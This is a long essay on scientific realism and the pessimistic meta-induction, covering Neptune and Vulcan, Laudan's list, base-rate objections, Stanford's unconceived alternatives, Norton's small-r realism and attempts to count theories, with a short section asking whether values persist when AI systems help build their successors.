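# What survives scientific revolutions: structural realism, the pessimistic meta-induction and the persistence of values

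## The problem of overturned theories and the terms of the dispute

Philosophers of science have disagreed for more than a century about how much of a successful theory one should believe, given that scientists have rejected so many successful ones. Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation, published in 1687, shows the difficulty. It states that every body attracts every other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. For two centuries astronomers used this law to calculate the motions of the planets, and in 1846 they used it to find a planet that nobody had recognised before.

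*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović 2016) recounts how Uranus kept departing from its calculated path, even after astronomers had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. To explain the discrepancies, they considered a collision with a comet, a resisting medium in space, a massive moon, and a law of gravity that changes at great distances. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and calculated what orbit an unseen planet would need to produce them. On 31 August 1846, he gave his final prediction of the planet's longitude as seen from the Sun, 325°58′. On the night of 23 September, at the Berlin Observatory, Johann Galle read out star positions from the telescope while Heinrich d'Arrest checked them against a new chart, until they came to one that was not on it. This was Neptune, and its true longitude was 326°57′, about one degree from the prediction.

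Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's point of closest approach to the Sun drifts a little faster than Newton's theory allows, but nobody ever found it. Newton's theory accounts for 531 arcseconds of the drift per century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, and leaves about 43 unexplained. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the remainder in 1915, but with a different account of gravity. In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that acts instantly across empty space. Einstein's theory has no such force. Instead, matter and energy curve space and time, and the planets follow the straightest paths possible through curved spacetime. The two accounts cannot both be true, although Newton's law remains a very good approximation within Einstein's theory.

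### Realism and the no-miracles argument

*Scientific realism* is the view that our most successful theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things we cannot observe. In 1999 Stathis Psillos, one of its main defenders, divided it into three theses: the world has a structure independent of our minds; we should read theories literally, as descriptions that are either true or false; and mature theories with predictive success are approximately true, so the things they posit, or things very like them, exist. Overturned theories cast doubt on the third thesis. Most of the argument concerns a theory's *ontology*, the things and properties that must exist if the theory is true. The ontology of Newton's theory, for example, included the force of gravity.

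Not everyone accepts Psillos's version of scientific realism. Norton (2026), in *The Proliferation of Scientific Realisms*, recalls that an editor surveying the field in 1984 counted ten doctrines by that name, and argues that the number has grown since. This variety matters because historical evidence that refutes one version may leave another untouched.

The main argument for realism starts from predictions like Le Verrier's. In *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, John Worrall gives roughly this version of the *no-miracles argument*. It would be a miracle if a theory had such predictive success and its account of what lies behind the phenomena were not even approximately correct. We should not accept a miracle when there is another explanation, and approximate truth is one. Worrall's example is Augustin Fresnel's theory that light consists of waves in an elastic medium filling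 all of space. Siméon Poisson worked out that, if Fresnel was right, the centre of the shadow of a small opaque disc should be as bright as if the disc were not there. Most of Fresnel's peers thought this refuted the theory. François Arago (who would later set Le Verrier to work on Uranus) did the experiment and found the bright spot, though Worrall adds that the real history was less clear-cut.

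The bright spot was a *novel prediction*, a correct prediction of a kind of fact that nobody had used in building the theory. Worrall rests the argument on such successes and excludes facts that theorists wrote into a theory after they knew them. If someone adjusts a theory until it yields a known result, the adjustment explains the agreement without any miracle. The test concerns how a theorist used the fact, not when it was discovered. Astronomers had known about Mercury's drift for over fifty years when Einstein derived it, yet it still counts in his favour on this criterion, because his equations contained no adjustable quantity that he could have set to match it.

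Worrall also narrows the argument by applying it to individual theories. Hilary Putnam and others had treated realism as the best explanation of the success of science as a whole. Worrall thinks there is no such single success to explain, only a separate case for realism about each theory that has made striking predictions. This makes the position easier to defend, since the failure of a mere working hypothesis no longer matters, but it also leaves the position more vulnerable to counterexamples. He concedes that the argument would lose all its force if even a minority of theories achieved striking predictive success despite being radically false.

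He claims only *approximate* truth for the theories that pass. No one should believe that quantum mechanics, despite its success, will survive intact, since its basic postulates fit badly with each other and with general relativity. More modest claims, such as that a water molecule contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, may be true without qualification. But philosophers have no agreed measure of how close to the truth a theory is, and Norton objects that calling a theory approximately true doesn't show where it fails. For example, Newton's theory gives very nearly the right numbers almost everywhere in the solar system. It is much harder to say whether "a force acts between the Sun and Neptune" is nearly right if no such force exists, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

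Some philosophers reject the demand for an explanation. J.J.C. Smart argued in the 1960s that without real electrons the behaviour of laboratory instruments would be a coincidence on a cosmic scale. Bas van Fraassen replied in 1980, as Lyons explains in *Scientific Realism* (2025), that if every regularity needs a deeper explanation, then so does any regularity we find at the deeper level, and the demand never ends. If the realist stops somewhere, the stopping point is arbitrary, and we may as well stop at what we can observe.

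Worrall answers with an argument from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. Kepler noticed that all of Tycho Brahe's recorded positions for a planet lay on one ellipse, and he inferred that the planet followed that ellipse, not that Tycho had happened to look only when the planet was crossing it. Everyone accepts this inference, including van Fraassen's followers, and it too rests on refusing to believe in a coincidence. The critics therefore rely on the same general type of reasoning, but this does not quite show that they must extend it to electrons, because an astronomer can look at the planet on another night and nobody can look at an electron in that way.

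### The "bankruptcy of science"

The historical objection predates the modern literature on it and was already a public controversy in Paris in the last years of the nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1889 the critic Ferdinand Brunetière asked whether natural selection might soon be forgotten like Descartes's vortices, the whirlpools of matter that were thought to carry the planets before Newton. Leo Tolstoy made the argument more explicit in an 1893 essay. He wrote that future generations would regard some of what passed for science in his day much as his contemporaries regarded medieval scholasticism, unless their century was an exception, which they had no right to suppose. In 1895, after a visit to the Vatican, Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt.

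The physiologist Charles Richet replied within weeks. He wrote that science had never promised to reveal the inner nature of things, yet had changed the world. He also used history to defend science. In 1823 two chemists had declared it almost certain that no one would ever find the colouring matter of the blood, and forty years later others had isolated haemoglobin and were studying it. Richet's example works well against people who say that science will never find something out, but it does not answer Tolstoy's point about theories that scientists had accepted and then dropped. Richet also conceded most of what a realist would want to defend when he gave up any claim to the nature of things.

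Two physicists looked for an answer that gave up less. Poincaré proposed in 1900 that the relations in a theory outlive its picture of the world. Ludwig Boltzmann agreed that something survives but saw no reason to limit it to relations. He argued that if the record of failure makes hypotheses about atoms insecure, it makes the equations insecure too, unless one can show that they survive unchanged. Physicists had also often needed assumptions about atoms to arrive at those equations. Within about a decade, Einstein's theory of Brownian motion (the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid) and Jean Perrin's measurements had convinced most of the doubters that atoms exist, as Boltzmann had held, and the controversy died down. The first round of the dispute therefore ended with scientists accepting a claim about what the world contains, which is an awkward precedent for the view that only relations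 last.

### The modern positions

The modern form of the objection, the *pessimistic meta-induction*, is that many past theories were as successful as ours and turned out to be false, so ours are probably false too. The best-known evidence for the premise is a list of past theories that Larry Laudan published in 1981. The argument is called a "meta"-induction because it generalises about theories rather than the things they describe.

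*Structural realism*, which Worrall revived in 1989 from Poincaré's remarks, is meant to accommodate both arguments. Structural realists believe what a successful theory implies about relations, usually in the form of equations, and withhold belief about the nature of the things related. The equations would then explain the success, and the discarded ontologies would explain the long record of failure.

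The rival positions can be compared by what each would let an astronomer believe in October 1846. All of them allow belief in Neptune, which a traveller who came close enough could see with the naked eye. They disagree about gravity. A full realist believes that a force of attraction acts across space between Neptune and Uranus, more or less as Newton's theory describes. An instrumentalist treats the theory as a device for calculating where to point the telescope and sees no further question about whether the force exists. Van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism* is close to instrumentalism but holds that the claim about the force is literally true or false. On this view, one can accept the theory and work with it while believing only that it is correct about what we can observe.

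*Selective realism* is a family of views between these. A selective realist believes only the parts of a theory that produced its success. These are its *working posits*, the assumptions needed to derive its successful predictions. Structural realism and entity realism both belong to this family. Entity realists believe in the things a theory describes but distrust the theory itself, which is nearly the opposite of what structural realists do.

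Krajnović relates that Le Verrier's paper of June 1846 placed the unknown planet about 38 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, following a numerical pattern called the Titius–Bode rule. Neptune's actual distance is about 30 times the Earth's. A selective realist has to show that the successful prediction of the planet's direction did not depend on the wrong figure. Now that Neptune has been found, one can at least check this. Norton doubts that anyone can tell which parts of a new theory contribute to its success, and this objection matters a great deal if the aim is to say in advance what will last.

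### Why the dispute bears on values

The same question of what will last now arises about commitments as well as theories, because AI companies have begun to use their systems to build the next ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes this as a growing practice and proposes ways to track it. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports the company's figures, by which Claude led 26% of its model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Led" here means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, still under human supervision. A *successor system*, one that people train or design with the help of an earlier system, may revise what the earlier one concluded about the world, possibly including what a person is or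 what counts as harm or consent. A commitment framed in the older terms might then no longer apply to anything, like a belief about Newton's force, or it might carry over with small corrections, as Newton's law did. The comparison with science is weakest on novel predictions, which realists rely on most as a reason to trust a theory. There is no agreed equivalent for a value, so a value might persist through many successors only because each one copied it from the last.

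### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Analysis of the arguments can establish whether the failure of past theories gives any reason to doubt present ones. The answer depends largely on the *base rate*, the share of all theories considered, successful or not, that are true. Counts of past theories and polls of specialists could supply some of the numbers needed, though the totals will depend on what one counts as a theory and as a success. Case studies can show that particular equations were kept after the theories they came from were abandoned, or that a discarded idea was actually used to derive a novel prediction. Given what Worrall concedes, a few well-documented cases of the second kind would weaken the case for realism more than a long list of theories with modest successes. Formal results bear on a prior question, whether a claim purely about structure has any content beyond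 what we can observe.

The evidence about values is thinner. The historical record can show which moral beliefs lasted while others changed, but lasting doesn't prove they were right. Mathematical work can determine when an agent's goal can be translated from one model of the world into another, and whether there is only one translation. Experiments can measure what separately and successively trained AI systems have in common, at least for the systems built so far.

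## Arguments from past failure to present doubt

The pessimistic meta-induction is a family of arguments with different conclusions. Some philosophers conclude that present theories are false, or even that the things they describe do not exist. Others conclude only that a theory's success gives us no good reason to believe it. An objection can defeat the stronger conclusions without defeating this weaker one.

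### Putnam and Hesse

Putnam's version is about reference. A term *refers* if the thing it names exists. "Oxygen" refers, while "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off, does not. In 1978 Putnam, then a defender of realism, warned that realism would face a disastrous "meta-induction" if the terms of past theories had all failed to refer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the argument's premise, that no term used in science more than fifty or so years ago referred, and its conclusion, that no term used now will turn out to refer, except perhaps terms for observable things.

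This would be worse for realists than a proof that present theories are false. A theory of electrons can contain many mistakes even if electrons exist, but if "electron" refers to nothing, the theory has no subject. The premise is just as extreme, though, and a single old term that still refers, such as John Dalton's "atom", makes it false. Putnam's own defence was a causal theory of reference, developed from Saul Kripke's work. On this theory, a term picks out whatever causes the effects that led people to introduce it, so everyone who has theorised about "electricity" has been talking about the same thing, however badly they described it. But this makes reference too easy. If chemists introduced "phlogiston" to name whatever is responsible for burning, and that is enough for the word to refer, then it arguably referred to oxygen all along.

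Mary Hesse argued in 1976 from what she called the *principle of no privilege*, that our own theories are as liable to radical change as past ones were. Her argument runs as follows:

1. The history of science contains a series of ontologies, and scientists have kept replacing them.
2. Ours has no special standing in the series, so either all of these ontologies are true or all are false.
3. They contradict one another, so they cannot all be true.
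4. Therefore they are all false, including ours.

The second step goes too far. Suppose five equally reliable witnesses give incompatible accounts of a robbery. At most one account is right, and since we have no reason to favour any of them, we should give each at most a one-in-five chance of being right. It doesn't follow that all five are wrong. Hesse's principle supports low confidence in our ontology, and lower confidence as the list of rejected rivals grows, but it doesn't support her stronger conclusion.

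The third step can also be disputed. If Dalton and modern chemists were both talking about atoms, they disagree about what atoms are like but agree that atoms exist. Whether their ontologies conflict therefore depends on one's theory of reference, and Hesse cannot just assume one on which they conflict. She also acknowledged that the principle rests on an induction from history, so anyone who rejects the induction has little reason to accept the principle.

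William Newton-Smith drew a similar lesson in 1981. Physicists had eventually rejected all their past theories, so he thought we should expect them to find any theory false within about 200 years. He remained a realist because a false theory can still be nearer the truth than the one before it, which would explain why later theories predict better. Most realists now hold a similar view, so even a sound argument that present theories are strictly false does little damage to their position. A critic has to show that successful theories were not even close to the truth.

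### Laudan's list

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set out to show this. Putnam, Richard Boyd and others had presented realism as an empirical hypothesis that the success of science confirms. Laudan reasoned that, if so, the history of science can also refute it. He counted a theory as successful if it had worked in a variety of explanations, had led to confirmed predictions and had broad scope. He also held that no theory is approximately true if its central terms fail to refer. If nothing like a gene existed, for instance, no genetic theory would be approximately true, however well it did in experiments.

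Laudan's main example was the family of invisible fluids and ethers in the physics of the 1830s and 1840s. Physicists used an electrical fluid to explain why oppositely charged bodies attract, and a heat fluid, caloric, to explain how heat spreads. They used an optical ether to explain reflection, refraction and polarisation, and a theory of this ether predicted Fresnel's bright spot. None of these substances exists. The atomic theories of the same period were about something real, yet he judged them a dismal failure by comparison.

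Laudan's full list has twelve entries. Besides phlogiston, caloric and the optical and electromagnetic ethers, it includes the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy, the four humours of medicine, the effluvia that were supposed to explain static electricity, and a geology that relied on Noah's flood. The remaining four are the vibratory theory of heat, vital forces in physiology, circular inertia and spontaneous generation. He added that he could extend the list "ad nauseam".

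He also gave examples of the reverse. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was strikingly unsuccessful for about thirty years before geologists adopted a modified form of it. If a theory can be right about what exists and still fail, being right about what exists does not by itself explain success.

For every highly successful past theory that we now think refers, Laudan wrote in the paper, "I daresay" one could find half a dozen once successful theories that we think do not. He hadn't counted to get this famous ratio, and someone who treated the two ethers as one theory would get a different total. Worrall calls the estimate outrageous. His own criterion requires novel predictions and leaves only Fresnel's theory on the list, although Psillos would keep caloric as well. The theory of crystalline spheres, for example, fails the criterion because its theorists embedded the planets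 in rotating spheres to explain why they all go round, and nobody could test the spheres in any other way.

If we nonetheless accept the ratio and treat it as evidence about present theories, the argument is an ordinary induction: most successful past theories were far from the truth, so most successful present theories probably are too. Its strength depends on how many past theories the sample includes, how they were chosen and how closely they resemble present ones. Laudan's list is a weak sample by these standards, because he chose theories that had failed and they date from before the twentieth century. A later section discusses attempts to improve on it with random samples.

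### The deductive versions

Laudan himself never described his argument as an induction, as Norton's *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism* (2025) points out. His stated conclusion was that success gives no warrant for believing that a theory's central terms refer. Psillos accordingly reconstructed the argument in 1996 as a *reductio*, which starts from the realist's own claim and tries to undermine it:

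1. Suppose that today's successful theories are close to the truth.
2. Then past theories were not, because they posited things and laws that today's theories leave out.
3. Yet those past theories were successful.
4. So success is no sign of closeness to the truth, and we have lost our reason for supposing the first premise.

Even if this argument is sound, present theories might all be true, and the realist would only lose the reason for thinking so. Psillos rejects the second premise. He and Philip Kitcher argue that past theories were partly right, and that the parts that produced their predictions are still in use. Selective realism began with this argument, which shifted the dispute from how many theories were discarded to what those theories contained.

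Lyons aims a simpler argument at theories with novel success. Put briefly:

1. If every theory with novel success were true, there would be no false theories with novel success.
2. There are false theories with novel success.
3. So the realist's claim is false, and so is the claim that such successes would be miracles.

One of his cases is Kepler, who believed that a force from the Sun pushes the planets around it and correctly predicted from this that the Sun spins. One such case is enough to refute a claim about all successful theories, just as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, and more cases would not make the reasoning any more valid. The induction, by contrast, depends on having many cases, because one past failure is almost no evidence of what will happen to today's theories.

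Lyons's argument also has the advantage that it doesn't rely on present science to identify which theories are false. If two theories contradict each other and both made successful novel predictions, then at least one false theory had novel success.

Psillos and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem objected in 2017 that if one case is enough, the rest of the historical record is irrelevant. Lyons replies that further cases make the second premise more secure, since historians may dispute any single example, and that each is another success realists cannot explain. This seems right, but Lyons thereby concedes that the argument's force in practice comes from accumulating cases, even though one is logically enough.

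One counterexample refutes only a claim without exceptions, so a realist can retreat to the claim that theories with novel success are *usually* close to the truth. Lyons thinks this gives up the no-miracles argument, which, as Worrall concedes, fails if there is even a minority of exceptions. He also argues that the historical record better supports the rival hypothesis that all theories with novel success are false, though he doesn't believe this hypothesis and uses it only for comparison. He says that every false theory with novel success supports it and that nothing counts against it, because we have no independent way to identify a theory as true. But this is hardly a fair test, because if no success could ever count in the realist's favour, the realist would lose whatever the history had been.

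Lyons's argument about approximate truth is harder to answer. A theory that matched present physics except for a change in the electron's charge of as little as one part in a billion would be extremely close to present physics by any ordinary standard. However, the charges in ordinary matter would no longer cancel, and the theory would predict that matter repels matter. Closeness to the truth therefore doesn't guarantee success. Lyons concludes that realists face a dilemma, because a definition of "approximately true" loose enough to cover theories like Fresnel's no longer explains why a theory succeeds, while one strict enough to explain success forces them to classify more past successes as miracles.

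Worrall has an answer for at least some cases. On his view, calling an old theory approximately true just means that the new theory retains its structure, exactly or as a limiting case. Since the old theory's predictions followed from its equations, retaining those equations is enough to explain its success. However, this account lets us say only how true a theory looks from the standpoint of its successor.

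### The base-rate objection

Once realists say "usually", proportions matter, and in 2001 Peter Lewis argued that people had misread them. Suppose that scientists have proposed 1,000 theories, of which 2% are true, and that every true theory succeeds but only 5% of the false ones do. Success is then a good test of truth, but 49 of the 980 false theories succeed along with all 20 true ones. The probability that a successful theory is true is therefore 20/69, or about 0.29. Most successful theories in this example are false because false theories greatly outnumber true ones.

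The result changes completely with the base rate, even if the test stays the same:

| Base rate of true theories | True theories that succeed | False theories that succeed | Probability that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | about 8 | about 50 | about 0.14 |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | about 0.29 |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | about 0.95 |

The top row gives Laudan's ratio of roughly six successful false theories for every successful true one. In every row, success multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 20, so odds of 1 to 49 become 20 to 49, and even odds become 20 to 1. Lewis's own example uses a less accurate test, which is wrong one time in five for true and false theories alike, and a base rate of 1 true theory in 25. Of 1,000 theories, 192 false ones and 32 true ones would then succeed, a ratio of exactly six to one.

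So even if Laudan was right about the ratio, it doesn't show that success is a bad test of truth. The inference from "most successful theories were false" to "success is no sign of truth" therefore fails, and the reductio also needs that inference if the realist claims only a probable connection between success and truth. This point is less useful to someone deciding what to believe, because a physicist who lived when six in seven successful theories were false would usually have been wrong to believe one, even if success was a good test.

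Lewis answers that true theories were scarce in the past and are common now. Worrall finds such a change fanciful, and adds that a realist should take little comfort from a history in which 24 out of 25 theories were false. But Lewis needs a smaller change than this suggests, because the share of candidate theories that are true must be higher than in the past but need not reach half. With the error rates in the table, a successful theory is more likely true than false once that share passes 1 in 21. With Lewis's own error rates, it has to pass 1 in 5.

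A stricter test would help too. Suppose that only half a percent of false theories make successful novel predictions, while all true ones do. At a base rate of 2%, about 25 of 1,000 theories would succeed, 20 of them true, so a successful theory would have a 0.80 probability of being true. This is a good reason for realists to insist on novel predictions. But nobody has measured the error rate or the base rate, so we can calculate which values would support realism but not which values are correct.

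### Whether either argument is about probabilities

The no-miracles argument has the same gap. Colin Howson showed this in 2000 with a medical example, which Worrall retells with slightly different numbers. In the example, a test never misses a disease and gives a false alarm for one healthy person in a thousand. If the disease affects one person in a million, testing a million people will find about one real case and produce about a thousand false alarms. Someone who tests positive therefore has about one chance in a thousand of being ill. In the same way, a theory that was improbable enough beforehand can still be probably false after its prediction succeeds, even when that success was certain if the theory is true and very unlikely if it is false.

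P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender concluded in 2004 that the main arguments on both sides commit the same fallacy. They suggested that the no-miracles argument attracts people because people tend to neglect base rates, which is also why the medical example misleads them. They recommended giving up general arguments about science and examining the evidence for particular theories. They thought structural realism had lost its purpose, since Worrall had designed it to reconcile two arguments that both fail.

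Worrall replies that neither argument was meant as a probability calculation. Patients come from a population in which some fraction has the disease, but theories aren't drawn at random from a population. If the population is all the possible rivals to a theory, it is infinite, and we have no principled way to weight its members. If it is the accepted theories of a mature science, their success isn't a matter of chance, because scientists wouldn't have accepted them without it. He therefore treats the no-miracles argument as an intuition that makes realism the default position, and says he feels its pull while being "definitely immune" to the base-rate fallacy.

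He restates the historical argument as a challenge. Every fundamental theory that scientists now accept in a mature science contradicts a previously accepted theory that it replaced. Unless our evidence differs in kind from that of earlier scientists, we should expect our own fundamental theories to be contradicted and replaced too. The word "fundamental" matters because scientists seldom abandon less basic claims. For example, they have accepted that light travels at a finite speed since Ole Rømer's work on Jupiter's moons in the seventeenth century, although they have changed their minds several times about what light is.

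Peter Lipton suggested that our theories may escape the fate of their predecessors because the evidence for them is better. Worrall compares this to arguing that nobody will ever break the 100-metre record because the current record is better than the earlier ones. Gerald Doppelt claims that today's best theories differ in kind from earlier ones because they meet standards of confirmation that earlier scientists could not have met. But earlier scientists could have said the same about their own predecessors, so Doppelt has to add that standards change more slowly than theories do.

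Worrall is right that the urn is a poor model of how scientists arrive at theories, but I doubt he can do without prior plausibility. Peter Vickers's list of people who made successful predictions from false theories includes Immanuel Velikovsky, who held that Venus had recently been expelled from Jupiter and correctly predicted that it would be hot. Hardly anyone concluded that he was right about Jupiter, because the theory was so implausible to start with. Worrall excludes such cases by requiring that a theory be unified and not contrived, but this requirement itself looks like a judgment of prior plausibility. His reply saves both arguments from the charge of fallacy, but it leaves no way to say how strong either of them is when they conflict.

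### Unconceived alternatives

The no-miracles argument faces a further difficulty that does not depend on base rates. When Arago looked for the bright spot, physicists had two main theories of light, Fresnel's wave theory and a particle theory that implied there would be no spot. If those had been the only possibilities, the experiment would have proved Fresnel right. But physicists later replaced his theory with one about electromagnetic fields and then with one about photons, neither of which anyone had thought of at the time.

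Several philosophers have worried that the true theory may be one nobody has thought of. Lyons traces this worry back to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1867 that besides the known hypotheses about light there were "probably a thousand more" that our minds are unfitted to conceive. In 1989 van Fraassen observed that the best available explanation may only be the best of a bad lot, so before we believe it, we need a reason to think that the truth is among the theories we have considered.

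In 2006, Kyle Stanford added a historical argument he called the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. Scientists often settle on a fundamental theory by eliminating its rivals, but this leads to the truth only if the true theory is among the candidates. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. So our own theories probably have such alternatives too. Stanford means ordinary scientific theories that nobody has thought of yet, not the artificial rivals that philosophers can always construct, such as a theory that agrees with Newton's only until some future date.

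This induction generalises about theorists, whereas Laudan's list concerns theories, so it is less vulnerable to the familiar realist reply that quantum theory has much better evidence than the caloric theory had. Better evidence doesn't make physicists better at imagining alternatives, though it does rule out many possible theories, including ones nobody has imagined. If the argument works, it shows that eliminating rivals is an unreliable way to choose fundamental theories, but it gives no further reason to think that any particular theory is false.

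Realists can also reply that the argument needs the unconceived theories to be radically different from ours. General relativity was an unconceived alternative to Newton's theory in 1846. Le Verrier's ignorance of it did not undermine his belief in Neptune, or in the inverse-square law as a very good approximation, but only the belief that a force acts across empty space. If the theories we have failed to imagine resemble ours as closely as Einstein's equations resemble Newton's, the problem hardly affects structural realists, although it remains serious for anyone who believes the whole theory. Stanford responds that realists use hindsight to decide which parts of a theory mattered, and only detailed case studies can settle that. Lyons objects that Stanford does not show that the superseded theories in his examples made successful novel predictions. Unless he does, a realist who demands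 novel success can set the examples aside.

### Norton's small-r realism

Norton's answer to Stanford is that "fallibility is not failure". We might be wrong because of a theory that nobody has conceived, but that possibility does not justify inferring that we are wrong. *Small-r realism* (Norton 2025) develops this into a general position by separating two ideas that realists usually combine: that evidence can tell us about the deeper nature of the world, and that present science has used it successfully to do so. Norton argues that only the first can be a general principle. Small-r realism is the view that experience can very strongly support the truth of scientific claims, but never make them certain. Whether a particular science has such support is a question about that science. For example, Norton agrees with Carl Hoefer that modern chemistry is ready for a realist reading and quantum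 theory is not.

Norton makes several objections to the pessimistic meta-induction. One, taken from Elay Shech, is that an induction needs background facts to justify it. We can generalise about the melting point of a metal from a few samples because samples of a metal are alike in the relevant way. Shech looked for a similar likeness between past and present theories in scientists' methods, traits and ways of explaining things, and found nothing uniform enough. Norton's main objection is that pessimists discount the evidence for present theories without examining it. They would have a chemist doubt that oxygen explains burning because earlier chemists were wrong about phlogiston. He also finds the argument self-defeating, because if we can't trust inductions in our best science, we should trust a rough induction about the history of science even less.

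The last objection works against an induction but not against Lyons, whose argument is deductive. Lyons's argument does not count against Norton's small-r realism, though, because Norton never claims that success guarantees truth. The two nearly agree about what history refutes, but they differ over what is left of realism. Lyons keeps it only as a claim about the aim of science, which he thinks is to find truths of a particular kind. Norton objects that having an aim does not guarantee achieving it, and holds that we should believe claims with very strong support.

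Norton uses life expectancy to show that we can live with fallibility. An American aged 20 can expect to live another 20,319 days on average. Someone who concludes each morning that today will not be their last will be right on all of those days but one, and it would be foolish to refuse to draw the conclusion just to avoid that one mistake. The example is persuasive for scientific claims in general, since the great majority of them probably hold up, but less so for fundamental theories. Norton says that classical physics had very strong support before relativity and quantum theory showed that it was wrong. If the same has happened to most fundamental theories, their failures are not rare exceptions. Norton doesn't estimate how often fundamental theories with very strong support have turned out to be wrong.

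Norton also criticizes selective realists. He argues that the evidence for a well-developed theory usually supports all its parts, so structural realists cannot justifiably dismiss the non-structural parts in advance. Nor, he argues, can they promise that the structure will survive, because that would rest on fallible induction. Worrall, however, claims only that it is reasonable to expect future theories to retain present equations as past theories have been retained.

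But that expectation is itself an induction from history, so Shech's question applies to it too: what do past and future cases have in common that would make equations last? Worrall suggests one possible answer, that physicists usually require a new theory to reproduce the old one's equations wherever the old one worked. This makes equations likely to survive, but it also offers a less flattering explanation of their survival, that physicists put them there on purpose. Worrall replies that theories built this way have also made successful new predictions, which copying the old equations would not explain.

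## Counting theories and polling experts

Laudan guessed his six-to-one ratio of failed to surviving theories, and in 2013 the philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to count instead. He searched reference works for the word "theory", found 124 instances and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 29 of these theories, had abandoned 6 and were debating 5. Mizrahi concluded, in an optimistic induction set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that since 72% of the sampled theories are accepted, about 72% of all theories are.

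Mizrahi uses random samples because, he says, critics of realism choose their own examples. In *Historical Inductions*, he makes this complaint about Laudan's list, the eight episodes behind Stanford's argument, and twenty false theories with successful predictions that Vickers collected. Such cases might all be exceptions, he argues, like students who score high on a standardised test and then fail at college. In 2016 he extended the argument from theories to the things they posit. He reasoned that if the history of science were a graveyard, random samples would contain significantly more abandoned theories and posits than surviving ones, and they do not.

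### What the sample measures

Random sampling keeps Mizrahi's own preferences out of the selection, but not those of the people who compiled the reference works. The editor of a chemistry dictionary has good reason to explain current theories of bonding but little reason to explain every abandoned account of chemical affinity.

The result also depends on what counts as a single theory. In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Ludwig Fahrbach imagines 100 scientific fields, each with one theory at a time, in which scientists have replaced the theory three times. They have then refuted 300 of 400 successful theories, or three quarters. A dictionary that covered only the 100 current theories would contain no refuted ones. Anyone who regarded the successive theories in a field as versions of one theory would find far fewer refutations.

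Mizrahi readily treats different theories as the same when he argues against Stanford. He traces the idea of evolution back to Empedocles, who in the fifth century BC explained the origin of living things by the influence of Love and Strife, and concludes that earlier naturalists had not failed to conceive of it. But if Empedocles and Darwin held the same theory, so did many pairs of scientists we normally call rivals, and hardly any theory has ever been overturned. His better example is Gregor Mendel, who presented his experiments on heredity in 1865, three years before Darwin published a quite different hypothesis. Mendel had conceived of the alternative, although biologists took no notice of it until 1900.

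Mizrahi also did not select theories for their success. Realists defend theories that made novel predictions, and a theory picked at random from a dictionary may never have made one. He therefore estimated the share of named theories that scientists still accept, not the share of all theories, or of successful theories, that are true.

The sample is also small. If we treat it as a sample of theories in general, sampling error alone means that the true share of abandoned theories could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. That range casts doubt on the claim that scientists have abandoned most theories, but a smaller share could still be a problem for realism. Fahrbach distinguishes a strong premise, that scientists later refuted most successful theories, from a weak one, that they refuted a significant fraction, say 20%. He thinks the weak premise would undermine realism if we could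 project it onto present theories, because we wouldn't know which of them to trust. Mizrahi's figures are compatible with the weak premise.

The most serious problem is that scientists may still accept a theory only because there has not been time to overturn it. Suppose that every theory is false, that the total number ever proposed doubles every 20 years, and that scientists overturn each theory exactly 50 years after it is proposed. Scientists would by now have overturned about 18% of all theories and would still accept the other 82%. These proportions are close to Mizrahi's, so proportions like his could arise even if every theory were false.

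Seungbae Park's 2011 argument from recent theories has the same weakness. Park claims that, in light of current theories, most central terms of successful twentieth-century theories refer. Since the twentieth century produced far more theories than all earlier centuries together, he concludes that most central terms of successful past theories refer. But the recent theories have had the least time to fail, and Park judges them by present science, which the pessimist refuses to take for granted.

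Counts are more informative when the unit is clear and a later test can settle each case. Fahrbach cites a 2005 count by John Ioannidis, which covered 49 clinical studies that claimed a treatment worked and had each been cited more than 1,000 times. Later studies of comparable or larger size, with similar or better controls, contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects for another 16%. A count of theories has no obvious equivalent to these later studies.

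### The argument from the growth of science

Fahrbach tries to deal with the problem of youth by measuring a theory's age in scientific work instead of years. His rough measure of work is the number of journal articles, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for about three centuries. If annual output doubles every 20 years, so does the total ever produced. The total 80 years ago, four doublings back, was therefore 1/16 of today's, and the other 15/16, or about 94%, dates from the last 80 years. In general, the share of all work done during the last *n* doublings is 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

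Direct counts of articles give a similar result. Scientists published about 3 million articles up to 1915 and between 60 and 80 million up to 2010, so at most 5% of the total came before 1915. Scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list by then. Fahrbach concludes that Laudan's examples come from the first 5% of scientific work and provide little evidence about the rest.

He then looks at the last 50 to 80 years and finds that virtually none of the most successful theories were overturned. His examples of stability include the theory of evolution, the claim that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases, the number of natural chemical elements, and the claim that the brain is a network of neurons. If each piece of scientific work is a chance to find out that a theory is wrong, a theory that has lasted 80 years has survived most of the chances there have ever been. In the imaginary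 history above, by contrast, theories are overturned at set times, regardless of how much anyone tests them.

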